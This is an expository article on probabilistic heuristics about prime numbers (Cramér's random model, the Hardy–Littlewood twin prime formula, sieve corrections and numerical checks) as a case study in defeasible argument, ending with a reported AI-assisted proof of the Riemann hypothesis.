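# Probabilistic heuristics about prime numbers as a model for defeasible argument

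## How can fixed facts about primes be given probabilities?

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Whether a number is prime is a fixed fact, but number theorists often treat it as a matter of chance when they want to guess how many primes of some kind exist. They give each number a probability of being prime, multiply these probabilities as if the numbers were independent, and then correct the result for each connection they know about. Mathematicians call such reasoning a probabilistic heuristic. Its answers are usually good but occasionally quite wrong, and a single observation about divisibility can be enough to overturn them.

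This makes the primes a well-documented case of defeasible argument, which supports its conclusion until a further consideration overturns or revises it. The case interests researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, who want to turn this style of reasoning into a precise theory and apply it to neural networks. How far the primes support that goal depends on how the heuristics work, starting with what a probability can mean when nothing is random.

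### The density of the primes

Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and log for the natural logarithm. Rubinstein-Salzedo (2017), in *Could Euler have conjectured the prime number theorem?*, shows that Leonhard Euler already knew enough in the eighteenth century to arrive at the formula

π(x + 1) − π(x) ≈ 1/log x.

Taken literally, this is nonsense, as Rubinstein-Salzedo admits. The left side is 1 if x + 1 is prime and 0 if it isn't. The right side is a fraction that shrinks smoothly as x grows and contains no information about divisibility.

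The formula makes sense as a statement about many numbers at once. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed, from tables of primes up to 3 million, that about one in log x of the whole numbers near x is prime. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, confirms this in a precise form: the ratio of π(x) to the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x tends to 1 as x grows.

Near one million, log n is about 13.8, so 1,000 consecutive numbers should contain about 72 primes. The numbers from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000 contain 75. Longer stretches fit more tightly: the formula gives about 7,213 primes between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000, and the true number is 7,216, according to OEIS's *Number of primes between n×100000 and (n+1)×100000*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. (The theorem concerns limits, and strictly speaking it promises nothing about any one block of this size.)

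One legitimate way to speak of the probability that a number is prime is to let the randomness come from the choice of number. If we pick a number at random from those near n, the probability that it is prime is about 1/log n. The probability that a randomly picked x and x + 2 are both prime is just as well defined, but this doesn't help us estimate it, because it is the frequency of such pairs, which is what we wanted to find.

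### Cramér's random set

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér took another route and replaced the primes with a random set. Kourbatov (2014), in *The Distribution of Maximal Prime Gaps in Cramér's Probabilistic Model of Primes*, reprints the original description. There is an endless row of urns, one for each whole number, each holding black and white balls. For every n above 2, the chance of drawing a white ball from urn n is 1/log n. One ball is drawn from each urn, independently of the others, and the numbers of the urns that give white form the random set in Cramér's model. The actual primes are one of the infinitely many sets the draw could produce.

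Statements about the random set have genuine probabilities. If a property holds with probability 1 for the random set, one then conjectures that it holds for the primes. Cramér wrote that "we cannot in general conclude" that the property carries over, only that other methods may later prove some of the results this step suggests.

Granville and Lumley (2020) work through the simplest case in *Primes in short intervals*. The number of members of the random set up to N has an average of about the integral of 1/log t up to N. Its variance is roughly the same size, so the count typically differs from its average by roughly the square root of N. The corresponding statement for the primes is that π(N) stays within about N^(1/2) of the integral, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of N. Granville and Lumley note that this statement is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous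 claim about primes that has remained unproved for over a century.

The rule cannot recommend two conjectures that contradict each other, at least not for any list of properties one could write out in sequence. If each property on the list holds with probability 1, then so do all of them together, and hence some set has them all. *A note on the Cramér-Granville model* (2025) gives this argument for a refined version of the model, and it applies equally to the original. But that set need not be the primes. With probability 1 the random set contains infinitely many even numbers, whereas only one prime is even. Anyone using the rule therefore has to judge which questions it suits, and can judge wrongly. Pintz, in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, recalls that mathematicians trusted the model on "proper problems" for fifty years before Helmut Maier found in 1985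 that it gives wrong predictions for primes in short intervals.

Number theorists still use Cramér's model. Gilbreath's conjecture concerns a triangle of numbers whose first row is the primes and whose later rows each list the differences, ignoring signs, between neighbours in the row above. The conjecture is that every row after the first starts with 1, and computers have checked this for more than 300 billion rows. Chase, Hunter and Tao (2026), in *Gilbreath's conjecture*, could not prove it for the primes, so they proved a counterpart for a Cramér model. They first halved the gaps between odd primes, because those gaps are known to be even, and shifted the results to start at 0. They then replaced these numbers with independent random ones averaging about (log n)/2. With probability 1, all but finitely many rows of the resulting triangle start with 0 or 1, as the conjecture requires of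 every row in the halved version for the primes. They present the theorem as heuristic support for Gilbreath's conjecture and say that it is not a proof.

### Finitely many or infinitely many

A great many questions about primes ask whether something happens infinitely often. In a random model one can usually answer by adding up probabilities.

Suppose the nth event on a list has probability p(n). The sum p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … is the expected number of events that occur. If the sum is finite, the part of it beyond some distant point is tiny, and the chance that any event occurs beyond that point is no bigger than that part. So with probability 1, only finitely many of the events occur. If the sum is infinite, the part beyond any point is still infinite. If the events are also independent, the chance that none occurs beyond that point is the product of the later factors 1 − p(n), which is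 zero. So with probability 1, infinitely many of the events occur. These two results are the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

Independence matters in the second half. If a single coin toss decided every event, so that all of them happened on heads and none on tails, the expected number of events would be infinite, but there would be a one-half chance that none happened.

Soundararajan, in *Small gaps between prime numbers*, uses the lemma on the longest gaps between primes. In Cramér's model, a member n of the random set is followed by a gap longer than c(log n)² only if about c(log n)² draws in a row all fail. Each fails with probability 1 − 1/log n, so the chance of the whole run is about 1/n^c. Multiplying by the chance that n is in the set to begin with and adding over all n gives the expected number of such gaps:

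Σ 1/(n^c log n).

The sum is finite for c above 1 and infinite for c below 1. (Overlapping gaps aren't independent, but the sum still diverges for c below 1 if we use only separate blocks of numbers.) So the random set has infinitely many gaps close to (log n)², but only finitely many that are longer than that by any fixed percentage. Cramér conjectured the same for the primes, though Soundararajan thinks the true constant is probably larger than 1.

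### Multiplying by default

We can also reason this way without building a random set. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper from ARC, isolate the key step, which they call the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and of B, and know nothing about how the two are related, we estimate the probability that both happen by multiplying, and revise the answer if we later notice a relation. They argue only that, if we have to name some figure, ignorance gives us no reason to lean towards a positive correlation rather than a negative one.

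They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in nearly this form. Tao distinguishes two rules. Under the basic heuristic, we treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. Under the advanced heuristic, which is for events that have an obvious correlation but no others that anyone suspects, we first account for whatever causes the correlation and then treat the events as independent given that information.

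Much depends on what counts as "obvious". Rubinstein-Salzedo remarks that "one person's obvious reason may be another person's deep result". Neither rule includes a test for whether we have looked hard enough for such a reason.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19, illustrate the basic heuristic. By the prime number theorem, a random number x up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/log N, and so is x + 2. If we know of no relation between these two facts, or ignore any we do know of, we can multiply the probabilities. We then estimate that N/(log N)² of the numbers up to N begin a twin pair, or about 5,200 of the numbers up to a million. The sum of 1/(log n)² over all n is infinite, since its terms are eventually larger than those of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose sum is also infinite. By Borel–Cantelli reasoning, we should therefore expect infinitely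 many twin primes, with probability 1. Known corrections for divisibility multiply the estimate by about 1.32 but don't change this prediction. The twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many twin primes, is one of four problems about primes that Edmund Landau called "unattackable" in 1912. *The work of James Maynard* (Soundararajan, 2022) surveys the four problems, all of which were still open when it was written.

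The same method fails for consecutive numbers, n and n + 1. The only such pair of primes is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. But if n and n + 1 each have a chance of about 1/log N of being prime, multiplying the chances again predicts about N/(log N)² pairs up to N. That would give about 5,200 pairs up to a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all.

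The advanced heuristic deals with this by separating even n from odd n before multiplying. For n > 2, if n is even then n isn't prime, and if n is odd then n + 1 isn't, so the estimate is zero either way. But we could apply that rule only because we had already noticed that evenness matters. Nothing in the first calculation pointed to a problem. It had the same form as the twin prime argument, used the same theorem, and led us to the same figure with the same confidence.

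### Chance and defeasibility

Christiano and colleagues use this pair of examples to separate two ways in which an estimate is uncertain, and the first is chance. The basic heuristic predicts about 1.2 twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would not be very surprising. The model gives a probability for each possible count, so we can measure how surprising a result is. There are four pairs in this range, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. Four or more should turn up about 3 percent of the time if the average is 1.2, and about 7 percent of the time once we apply the correction factor of 1.32. This is a bit unusual, but it is no reason to abandon the method.

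The other kind of uncertainty is that we may have missed a relation between the events. The stated probability does not include this. The prediction of infinitely many consecutive primes had probability 1 and was false because of a missed relation, not bad luck. In the twin prime argument, "probability 1" means that if the pairs behave like independent events with these probabilities, the probability of only finitely many twin primes is 0. It does not mean that the conjecture is almost certainly true, because the calculation gives no figure for how confident we should be in that assumption.

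In the examples that Christiano and colleagues work through, the argument is therefore defeasible at only one step, where we multiply probabilities because we know of no relation between the events. Every other step is ordinary valid deduction. To object, someone must identify a relation, such as the fact that one of n and n + 1 is always even, and give a better figure for the product. The rest of the argument can then proceed as before.

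By contrast, no later discovery about divisibility could overturn a valid proof that there are infinitely many twin primes. But a proof has to rule out every relation that might interfere, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a heuristic argument takes account only of the ones noticed so far, so heuristic estimates are much easier to find. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of them, about 30 percent using Cramér's model. They rightly advise against taking those figures too seriously, because without formal rules it is hard to know how often one could find an equally convincing argument for something false.

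Gowers (2023) argues that probabilistic judgements about unproved statements are essential to how mathematicians search for proofs, since they have to decide which lines of attack to pursue.

A heuristic argument also differs from extrapolation. Someone who counts many twin primes and infers that they never run out is expecting an observed pattern to continue. The heuristic argument gives a reason why the pattern should exist and predicts its rate, and one could make it without having found a single twin pair. This independence from counts can be a weakness as well as a strength. For consecutive numbers, counting works far better, since the primes up to 100 include only one such pair. Up to a million, the heuristic predicts 5,200 pairs and there is still only 1. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, so even a number theorist who had overlooked that one of any two consecutive numbers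 is even would know to look for a missing relation.

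## How is the number of twin primes predicted?

Evenness made the estimate for n and n + 1 too high, but it makes twin primes more common than independence suggests, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Divisibility by 3, by 5 and by each larger prime then lowers the estimate a little. *Some Problems of 'Partitio Numerorum'; III* (Hardy and Littlewood, 1922) gives a formula that combines these effects. It matches the number of twin primes up to 100 million to within about one part in 8,000.

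### One prime at a time

If n is a random number from a long stretch of whole numbers, n and n + 2 are both odd with chance 1/2, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Two numbers picked independently would both be odd with chance only 1/4. The independence estimate must therefore be doubled to account for divisibility by 2.

If n leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, then 3 divides n, and if it leaves remainder 1, then 3 divides n + 2. So 3 divides neither number only when the remainder is 2, which has chance 1/3. For two independent numbers, the chance that 3 divides neither is (2/3)² = 4/9. Assuming independence therefore gives too high a chance, and we correct it by multiplying by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4.

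Soundararajan and Maynard (2019), in *On the Twin Prime Conjecture*, both carry this calculation through all the primes. For any prime p above 2, n must avoid two of the p possible remainders, so the correction factor is

(1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

| Prime p | True chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2 | Chance under independence | Factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
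| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.367 |
| all primes | | | | 1.3203 |

The factors approach 1 quickly (for p = 101 the factor is 0.9999), so the infinite product converges to a definite value. Number theorists usually write that value as 2C₂ and call C₂, about 0.66016, the twin prime constant.

Multiplying the factors for different primes is exact for any finite list of primes, so it requires no further presumption of independence. For example, by the Chinese remainder theorem, every possible combination of remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5 occurs exactly once among the numbers from 1 to 30. One remainder is acceptable for 2, one for 3 and three for 5, so there are 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 values of n for which neither n nor n + 2 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. They are 11, 17 and 29. Eight of the 30 numbers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5,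 so treating n and n + 2 as independent would give 30 × (8/30)², or about 2.13. The ratio of 3 to 2.13 is the 1.406 in the table.

Soundararajan, in *The Distribution of Prime Numbers*, starts from this kind of exact count. Numbers with no small prime factors roughly approximate the primes, so the heuristic step is to guess that the multiplier found for them also holds for the primes. Divisibility supplies only this multiplier, and the base rate of 1/(log n)² still comes from the prime number theorem, used once for n and once for n + 2.

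### The count up to 100 million

The earlier estimate of 5,200 twin pairs up to a million was low for two reasons. It left out the factor of 1.3203, and it treated every number up to a million as if it were as large as a million, when smaller numbers are more likely to be prime. We can fix the second fault by adding up the chances at each size, which gives the prediction

number of twin pairs up to N ≈ 1.3203 × ∫₂ᴺ dt/(log t)².

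For N = 10⁸, the naive guess is the value of the integral, about 333,530. Multiplying this by 1.3203 gives a corrected guess of 440,368. The true count, from a table in Maynard's article, is 440,312, so the naive guess is 24 percent too low and the corrected one is 56 pairs too high.

A valid correction can make the estimate worse. Correcting only for the fact that n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even doubles the naive guess to about 667,000, which is more than 50 percent too high and less accurate than the naive guess. Allowing for divisibility by 3 as well lowers the estimate to about 500,000, then 5 lowers it to 469,000 and 7 to 456,000. Christiano and colleagues accept that heuristic arguments generally behave this way, and don't require each new argument to improve the estimate. Twin primes are unusually manageable because we can write down the whole infinite list of corrections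 for divisibility, and the later ones are tiny.

The integral matters here about as much as the deeper-looking correction. Many statements of the prediction replace the integral with the simpler expression N/(log N)². The ratio of the two tends to 1 as N grows, but slowly. *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (Caldwell, 2021) tabulates both versions, and at 10⁸ the simpler one, even with the right constant, gives 389,107, which is 12 percent too low.

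### Any set of shifts

Nothing in the calculation is special to n and n + 2. Take any k different shifts h₁, …, h_k and ask how often n + h₁, …, n + h_k are all prime. For each prime p, let ν(p) be the number of different remainders that the shifts leave on division by p. To keep every one of the k numbers clear of p, n must avoid ν(p) remainders, whereas k independent numbers would all avoid p with chance (1 − 1/p)^k. The singular series of the set is the product of the resulting corrections over all primes:

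𝔖 = ∏ₚ (1 − ν(p)/p)/(1 − 1/p)^k.

The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, also called the prime tuples conjecture, is that whenever 𝔖 isn't zero, the number of suitable n up to x is approximately

𝔖 × ∫₂ˣ dt/(log t)^k,

with the ratio of the two tending to 1 as x grows. Leonard Dickson had already conjectured in 1904 that such patterns occur infinitely often unless divisibility by some prime rules them out. Hardy and Littlewood added the rate.

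There should be twice as many pairs of primes that differ by 6 as twin primes. (Other primes may lie in between, as 7 lies between 5 and 11.) The numbers n and n + 6 leave the same remainder on division by 3, so n has only one remainder to avoid instead of two. The factor for 3 becomes (2/3)/(4/9) = 3/2 instead of 3/4, and the factors for all other primes are the same as for twins. Polya (1959), in *Heuristic Reasoning in the Theory of Numbers*, found this pattern in a very short list, where 8 twin pairs and 16 pairs that differ by 6 have a first prime no bigger than 100. The prediction for pairs that differ by 4 is the same as for twins, since 3 doesn't divide 4.

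A difference of 30 gains from 5 as well as 3, and a difference of 210 also gains from 7. Caldwell's counts up to 10⁸ follow the predicted multiples closely:

| Difference | Predicted multiple of the twin prime count | Predicted pairs | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| 6 | 2 | 880,730 | 879,980 |
| 30 | 8/3 | 1,174,300 | 1,173,934 |
| 210 | 16/5 | 1,409,141 | 1,409,150 |

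Cramér's model gives practically the same count in all four rows.

The singular series can also be zero. The shifts 0, 2 and 4 leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3, which are all the possible remainders, so ν(3) = 3 and the factor for 3 is zero. This means that 3 always divides one of n, n + 2 and n + 4, so 3, 5, 7 is the only such triple of primes. Changing the last shift from 4 to 6 leaves the remainder 1 uncovered, and the singular series rises from 0 to about 2.86. The series is also zero for the pair n, n + 1, because the shifts 0 and 1 cover both remainders on division by 2. The formula therefore covers the failed prediction about consecutive primes as a special case and corrects it. Only primes up to k need to be checked for a zero factor, because k shifts cannot cover all p remainders if p is bigger than k.

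These corrections cancel out on average. For the prime 2, half of all differences are even and get a factor of 2, and the other half are odd and get 0, so the average is 1. For the prime 3, one difference in three is a multiple of 3 and gets 3/2, and the others get 3/4, which again averages to 1. The same happens at every prime. Soundararajan explains a theorem of Patrick Gallagher's that extends this to sets of any fixed size k. It states that the average of the singular series over all sets of k shifts up to some bound tends to 1 as the bound grows. So Cramér's model can be wrong about every particular difference and still do well on questions that add up over many differences, such as how often an interval a few times as long as the average gap contains exactly two primes.

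### From shifts to polynomials

Paul Bateman and Roger Horn extended the formula in 1962 from shifts of n to polynomials in n. The Bateman–Horn conjecture covers any finite list of different polynomials with whole-number coefficients, provided each has a positive leading coefficient, none factors into polynomials of lower degree, and no prime divides their product at every n. We replace ν(p) with the number of remainders of n on division by p for which p divides at least one of the polynomials' values. We also divide the estimate by the product of the degrees, because a polynomial of degree d has values of size about n^d, whose logarithm is about d log n.

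The simplest new case is n² + 1. Aletheia-Zomlefer, Fukshansky and Garcia (2018), in *The Bateman–Horn Conjecture*, begin with the uncorrected estimate, half the integral of 1/log t, which predicts about 2.88 million primes of this form for n up to 10⁸. The true number is about 3.95 million, or 1.372 times as many. They first try to correct the estimate by multiplying it by the chance that p doesn't divide n² + 1, for every prime p. But each chance is at most 1, so multiplying by them can't raise the estimate. The mistake is that 1/log t already accounts for the chance that p doesn't divide an ordinary number. Each chance therefore has to be divided by that chance, 1 − 1/p, which makes the product about 1.3728.

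### The circle method

Hardy and Littlewood reached their formula by the circle method rather than by adjusting probabilities. They had developed the method for problems about writing numbers as sums. They were wary of probabilistic arguments, and remarked in a footnote that probability is "not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics".

The method starts from an exact identity. For each prime p, draw an arrow of length 1 and turn it through p × θ full circles, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Let S(θ) be the sum of all the arrows, written as a complex number. Then

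number of twin pairs = ∫₀¹ |S(θ)|² e^(4πiθ) dθ,

apart from a trifle at the upper end of the range. When we multiply out |S(θ)|², we get one term for each ordered pair of primes p and q. If q = p + 2, the term equals 1 for every θ and adds 1 to the integral. Otherwise it makes a whole number of turns as θ runs from 0 to 1, and averages out to nothing.

The integrand is large only where many arrows line up, and this happens when θ is close to a fraction with a small denominator:

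- Near θ = 0 all the arrows point the same way. This peak contributes the naive estimate, which we can count as 1 unit.
- Near θ = 1/2 every odd prime's arrow has made some number of full turns plus a half turn, so they all point the opposite way. The sum is just as long, and this peak adds another 1.
- Near θ = 1/3 and 2/3 the arrows split evenly between two directions, because about half the primes leave remainder 1 on division by 3 and half leave remainder 2. The sum is half as long, its square is a quarter as large, and after multiplication by e^(4πiθ) the two peaks together contribute −1/4.
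- Near θ = 1/6 and 5/6 the same thing happens, for another −1/4.

So far the total is 1 + 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 3/2, which is 2 × 3/4, the product of the corrections for 2 and 3. (Near 1/4 and 3/4 the arrows split between opposite directions and cancel.) If we include every denominator, the sum factors into (1 + 1)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/36)…, which is the product found earlier. Number theorists call this product a "series" because Hardy and Littlewood first encountered it as a sum.

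The two derivations agree because both rest on the fact that primes spread evenly over the remainders open to them. The height of each peak reflects that spread for one denominator, and the correction for each p reflects it for one prime. The agreement between the derivations is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, since both would miss a dependence that had nothing to do with remainders. The probabilistic argument doesn't show what else might connect n with n + 2, but the circle method's identity places everything that might have been left out in the part of the integral where θ isn't near a simple fraction. Maynard expects that part to be small, but writes that number theorists do not know how to show this for twin primes, although they can for the problem of writing odd numbers as sums of three primes.

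### Where independence fails from the start

The argument so far took the density 1/log n from the prime number theorem. Assuming independence would give a different density. A number n is prime exactly when no prime up to √n divides it, and each prime p fails to divide n with chance 1 − 1/p. If these events were independent, the chance that n is prime would be the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes up to √n.

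Franz Mertens worked out the size of such products in 1874. His theorem states that the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes up to z is close to e^(−γ)/log z, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.5772, and e^(−γ) is about 0.5615. If z = √n, then log z is half of log n, so the product is

2e^(−γ)/log n ≈ 1.123/log n.

The product is 12 percent too high, however large n becomes. Near 10¹² it is about 0.0406, while the true density of primes is about 0.0362.

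We can also say that n is prime when no smaller prime divides it. The primes between √n and n rule out no further composite numbers, since every composite number has a prime factor no bigger than its square root. But including them halves the product, to 0.56/log n, or about 0.0203 near 10¹². Hardy and Littlewood thought this remark enough by itself to show "the unsatisfactory character of the argument". Their objection is reasonable, because two equivalent definitions of a prime lead to answers that differ by a factor of two, and we can discover this without knowing the right answer.

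Independence fails for the larger primes. Removing the multiples of every prime up to 10,000 from the numbers just below 10¹² leaves about 6.1 percent of them, and independence predicts this to within 1 percent. The primes from 10,000 to a million are still to be applied. If two different primes in this range, p and q, both divide one of the remaining numbers, the quotient after dividing by both must be either 1 or more than 10,000, because the number has no smaller prime factors. It can't be more than 10,000, because the number would then exceed 10¹². So the quotient is 1, which requires p and q both to be very close to a million. Two of these primes therefore almost never divide the same remaining number, while under independence this would happen regularly.

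Events that never overlap remove more numbers than independent events with the same probabilities. The probabilities 1/p for the primes between 10,000 and a million add up to just over 0.4. Since there is almost no overlap, these primes remove just over 40 percent of the survivors and leave a density of about 0.036. Independent events would remove only a third of the survivors and leave a density of 0.041. Nearly all of the 12 percent error arises in this range, because the numbers are too small to have several prime factors this large.

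If we sieve both n and n + 2 by the primes up to √n, we make the mistake twice. The estimate for twin primes is then too high by a factor of about 1.123², or 1.26, which would give about 555,000 pairs up to 10⁸ instead of 440,312. The Hardy–Littlewood formula avoids this error by taking the proved density of each number from the prime number theorem and using the products over p only to compare a pair with two independent numbers. An error in those products cancels if it affects both sides of the comparison equally. We still have to presume that it does, but this is a much milder presumption than independence among all the primes up to √n.

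Another way to calibrate is to stop the product at whatever point makes the density come out right. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large Prime Gaps and Probabilistic Models*, do this in a random model of the primes, and the stopping point is about n^0.56, or roughly 5.5 million for n near 10¹². Nothing about divisibility singles out that number. They choose it to match the prime number theorem. (The factor of 1.123 returns in predictions of the longest gaps between primes.)

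Christiano and colleagues use a version of the failed argument as an example of successful heuristic reasoning. They multiply 1 − 1/p over all primes below x, treat the result as the density of primes near x, and solve for a density f(x) consistent with this rule. Primes near x appear at rate f(x), and each one multiplies the product by 1 − 1/x, so f shrinks at the relative rate f(x)/x. The solution is f(x) = 1/(log x + c) for some constant c, which is the right density for large x. But the rule is false for the real primes. The product over primes below 10¹² is 0.0203, while the density near 10¹² is 0.0362, so the rule's estimate is too low by almost half. The independence argument still gives the right density because it describes a set built from scratch by the rule, and that set happens to thin out at the same rate as the primes.

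### Sylvester's constant and Brun's

Mathematicians actually made this mistake, first with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To count the ways of writing an even number N as such a sum, we count how often n and N − n are both prime. A prime that doesn't divide N rules out two remainders for n when divided by it, and a prime that divides N rules out only one, so the correction is the same as for pairs of primes that differ by N.

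James Joseph Sylvester proposed the first formula for the number of ways to write an even number N as a sum of two primes in 1871. He stated it in words, and *Goldbach's Theorem* (Hardy, 1922) puts it into symbols. The formula takes the number of primes up to N and multiplies it by (p − 2)/(p − 1) for each odd prime p up to √N that doesn't divide N. This factor is the chance that p doesn't divide N − n when n is a prime other than p. The formula depends on the factors of N in the right way, but its constant is too large by a factor of 2e^(−γ), or about 1.123. The error can be shown with Mertens' theorem, which came three years after Sylvester's formula.

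Viggo Brun, a pioneer of modern sieve methods, took up the problem in 1915. His argument naturally leads to a formula that is too large by a factor of 4e^(−2γ), about 1.26. Hardy observes that Sylvester's formula is the geometric mean of the correct one and Brun's. Sylvester took the count of primes as given for one of the two numbers and sieved the other up to √N, so the factor of 1.123 enters his formula once. It enters Brun's twice because he sieved both numbers.

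Brun's first step was a valid proof that counts the ways of writing N as a sum of two numbers, neither divisible by any prime on a fixed list. The error arises when the list grows to include all primes up to √N. Hardy and Littlewood thought that any formula for primes deduced from probability was "likely to be erroneous in just this way".

Hardy and Littlewood found the right constant in two ways, by the circle method and by a simple averaging argument that Paul Stäckel also discovered independently. The averaging argument assumes that the formula for the number of ways to write N as a sum of two primes has the right form but an unknown constant. The formula's predictions for every N up to some large x must add up to the number of pairs of primes whose sum is at most x, which is about x²/(2(log x)²) by the prime number theorem, and only one constant gives that total. This is calibration again,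 applied to the final formula instead of to the density of primes. It cannot show that the form is right, but it rules out both Sylvester's constant and Brun's without counting any actual cases.

Counts had favoured the wrong formula. Hardy and Littlewood report that, over the range of their table, Sylvester's formula fitted the data decidedly better than the simple form of the correct formula, which has (log N)² in the denominator. The simple form is much too low at such sizes, and Sylvester's constant, which is too high, makes up for part of the shortfall. Brun used the simple form to estimate the constant for twin primes from counts, and his result was badly wrong for the same reason. There are 1,224 twin pairs up to 100,000. The simple form gives 996 with the right constant and about 1,256 with one that is 1.26 times too large, so the wrong constant appears more accurate. The integral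 with the right constant gives 1,249. At 10¹⁵, the simple form is 19 percent too high with the inflated constant and 6 percent too low with the right one.

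## How well have the predictions held up?

Hardy and Littlewood published their formula in 1922, and it has no adjustable parameters. Computers have since counted the twin primes at least as far as 10¹⁸, far beyond any count that could have influenced the choice of constant.

### Counts

| N | Predicted twin pairs up to N | Actual pairs | Relative error | Error ÷ √(actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
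| 10⁶ | 8,248 | 8,169 | +0.97% | +0.9 |
| 10⁸ | 440,368 | 440,312 | +0.013% | +0.1 |
| 10¹⁰ | 27,411,417 | 27,412,679 | −0.0046% | −0.2 |
| 10¹² | 1,870,559,867 | 1,870,585,220 | −0.0014% | −0.6 |
| 10¹⁴ | 135,780,264,895 | 135,780,321,665 | −0.00004% | −0.2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10,304,192,554,497 | 10,304,195,697,298 | −0.00003% | −1.0 |
| 10¹⁸ | 808,675,901,493,606 | 808,675,888,577,436 | +0.0000016% | +0.5 |

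If every n began a twin pair by chance, independently of the others, the count would typically differ from its average by about its own square root, and by more than that in about one row out of three. The actual counts differ from the prediction by no more than their square roots in all seven rows, so they scatter around it about as much as random counts would, or slightly less.

The shrinking percentages are therefore less remarkable than they look, because the relative error of a random count shrinks in the same way. But large counts are a severe test of the constant. If 1.3203… were off by one part in ten million, the prediction at 10¹⁸ would be wrong by about 81 million pairs, almost three times the square root of the count.

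The formula is about as accurate for longer patterns. Up to 10⁸, it predicts 55,490 triples of primes n, n + 2, n + 6, and there are actually 55,600. It predicts 4,734 quadruples n, n + 2, n + 6, n + 8, and there are actually 4,768.

Typical gaps between primes fit the model's predictions less closely. In Cramér's model, the gap after a number near x has a chance close to e^(−λ) of being longer than λ log x, by the same reasoning as for the longest gaps. This is the exponential distribution, the usual law for waiting times between random events. Gallagher's theorem on the average of the singular series leads to the same law for the primes, if the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture holds uniformly enough over different sets of shifts.

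| | Longer than the average gap | Longer than 2 averages | Longer than 3 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes up to 10,000 | 34.2% | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Primes up to 1,000,000 | 35.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Exponential distribution | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.0% |

Among primes up to a million, gaps more than three times the average are still only a little over half as common as the law predicts. Their frequency is getting closer to the prediction, but slowly, because the law describes a limit and log x grows slowly. Someone who had only the primes below 10,000 would have good reason to doubt the law.

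The exponential curve also describes only the rough shape of the gap distribution. Among the primes up to a million, there are 8,143 gaps of length 4, 13,549 of length 6 and 5,569 of length 8. The exponential curve falls steadily, so it misses the peak at 6, which the Hardy–Littlewood correction for divisibility by 3 accounts for.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Cramér's model also predicts how much the number of primes up to x should differ from the integral of 1/log t. At x = 10¹⁸, the count in the random set would typically differ from the integral by about 155 million, while the actual count of primes is about 22 million below it. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the size of this error for every x, including values too large for any computer to reach.

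Bernhard Riemann connected the error with the zeta function in 1859. For s above 1, this function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard extension gives it a value at every complex number except 1. Suppose we go through the powers of primes up to x and add log p for each power of p. The total is

x − Σ x^ρ/ρ,

apart from some small terms, where ρ runs over the zeros of ζ whose real part lies between 0 and 1. If ρ = β + iγ, then x^ρ has size x^β and swings back and forth as log x grows, at a rate that depends on γ. Each zero therefore adds a wave to the distribution of the primes, and β determines how fast the wave grows.

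The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every one of these zeros has β = 1/2. If it is true, each wave grows like √x, and their sum stays below a constant times √x (log x)². Cramér's random set gives the same power of x, but there it comes from the variance of independent draws. A single zero with β = 0.6 would have produced waves that grow like x^0.6, and with probability 1 the random set's error doesn't grow that fast. Nobody could rule out such waves for the primes, and until 2026 nobody had even proved that the error stays below x^0.999.

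On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day, before anyone had reconstructed the whole argument in readable form. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own check succeeded and describes a version from 25 November, which Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten in about 76,000 lines.

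The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that control how primes spread over the possible remainders on division by a number q. For example, 39,175 of the odd primes up to a million leave remainder 1 on division by 4, and 39,322 leave remainder 3. Each figure is about 74 away from an even split, while a fair coin tossed as many times would typically be off by 140. Under the generalized hypothesis, such errors for the primes up to x are at most about √x, up to powers of log x. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Guo, 2026) uses the hypothesis in this form. The Hardy–Littlewood constant depends on the spread over remainders. Mathematicians had known since the nineteenth century that, for any fixed q, the spread evens out in the limit, so the new result concerns how quickly it does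 so.

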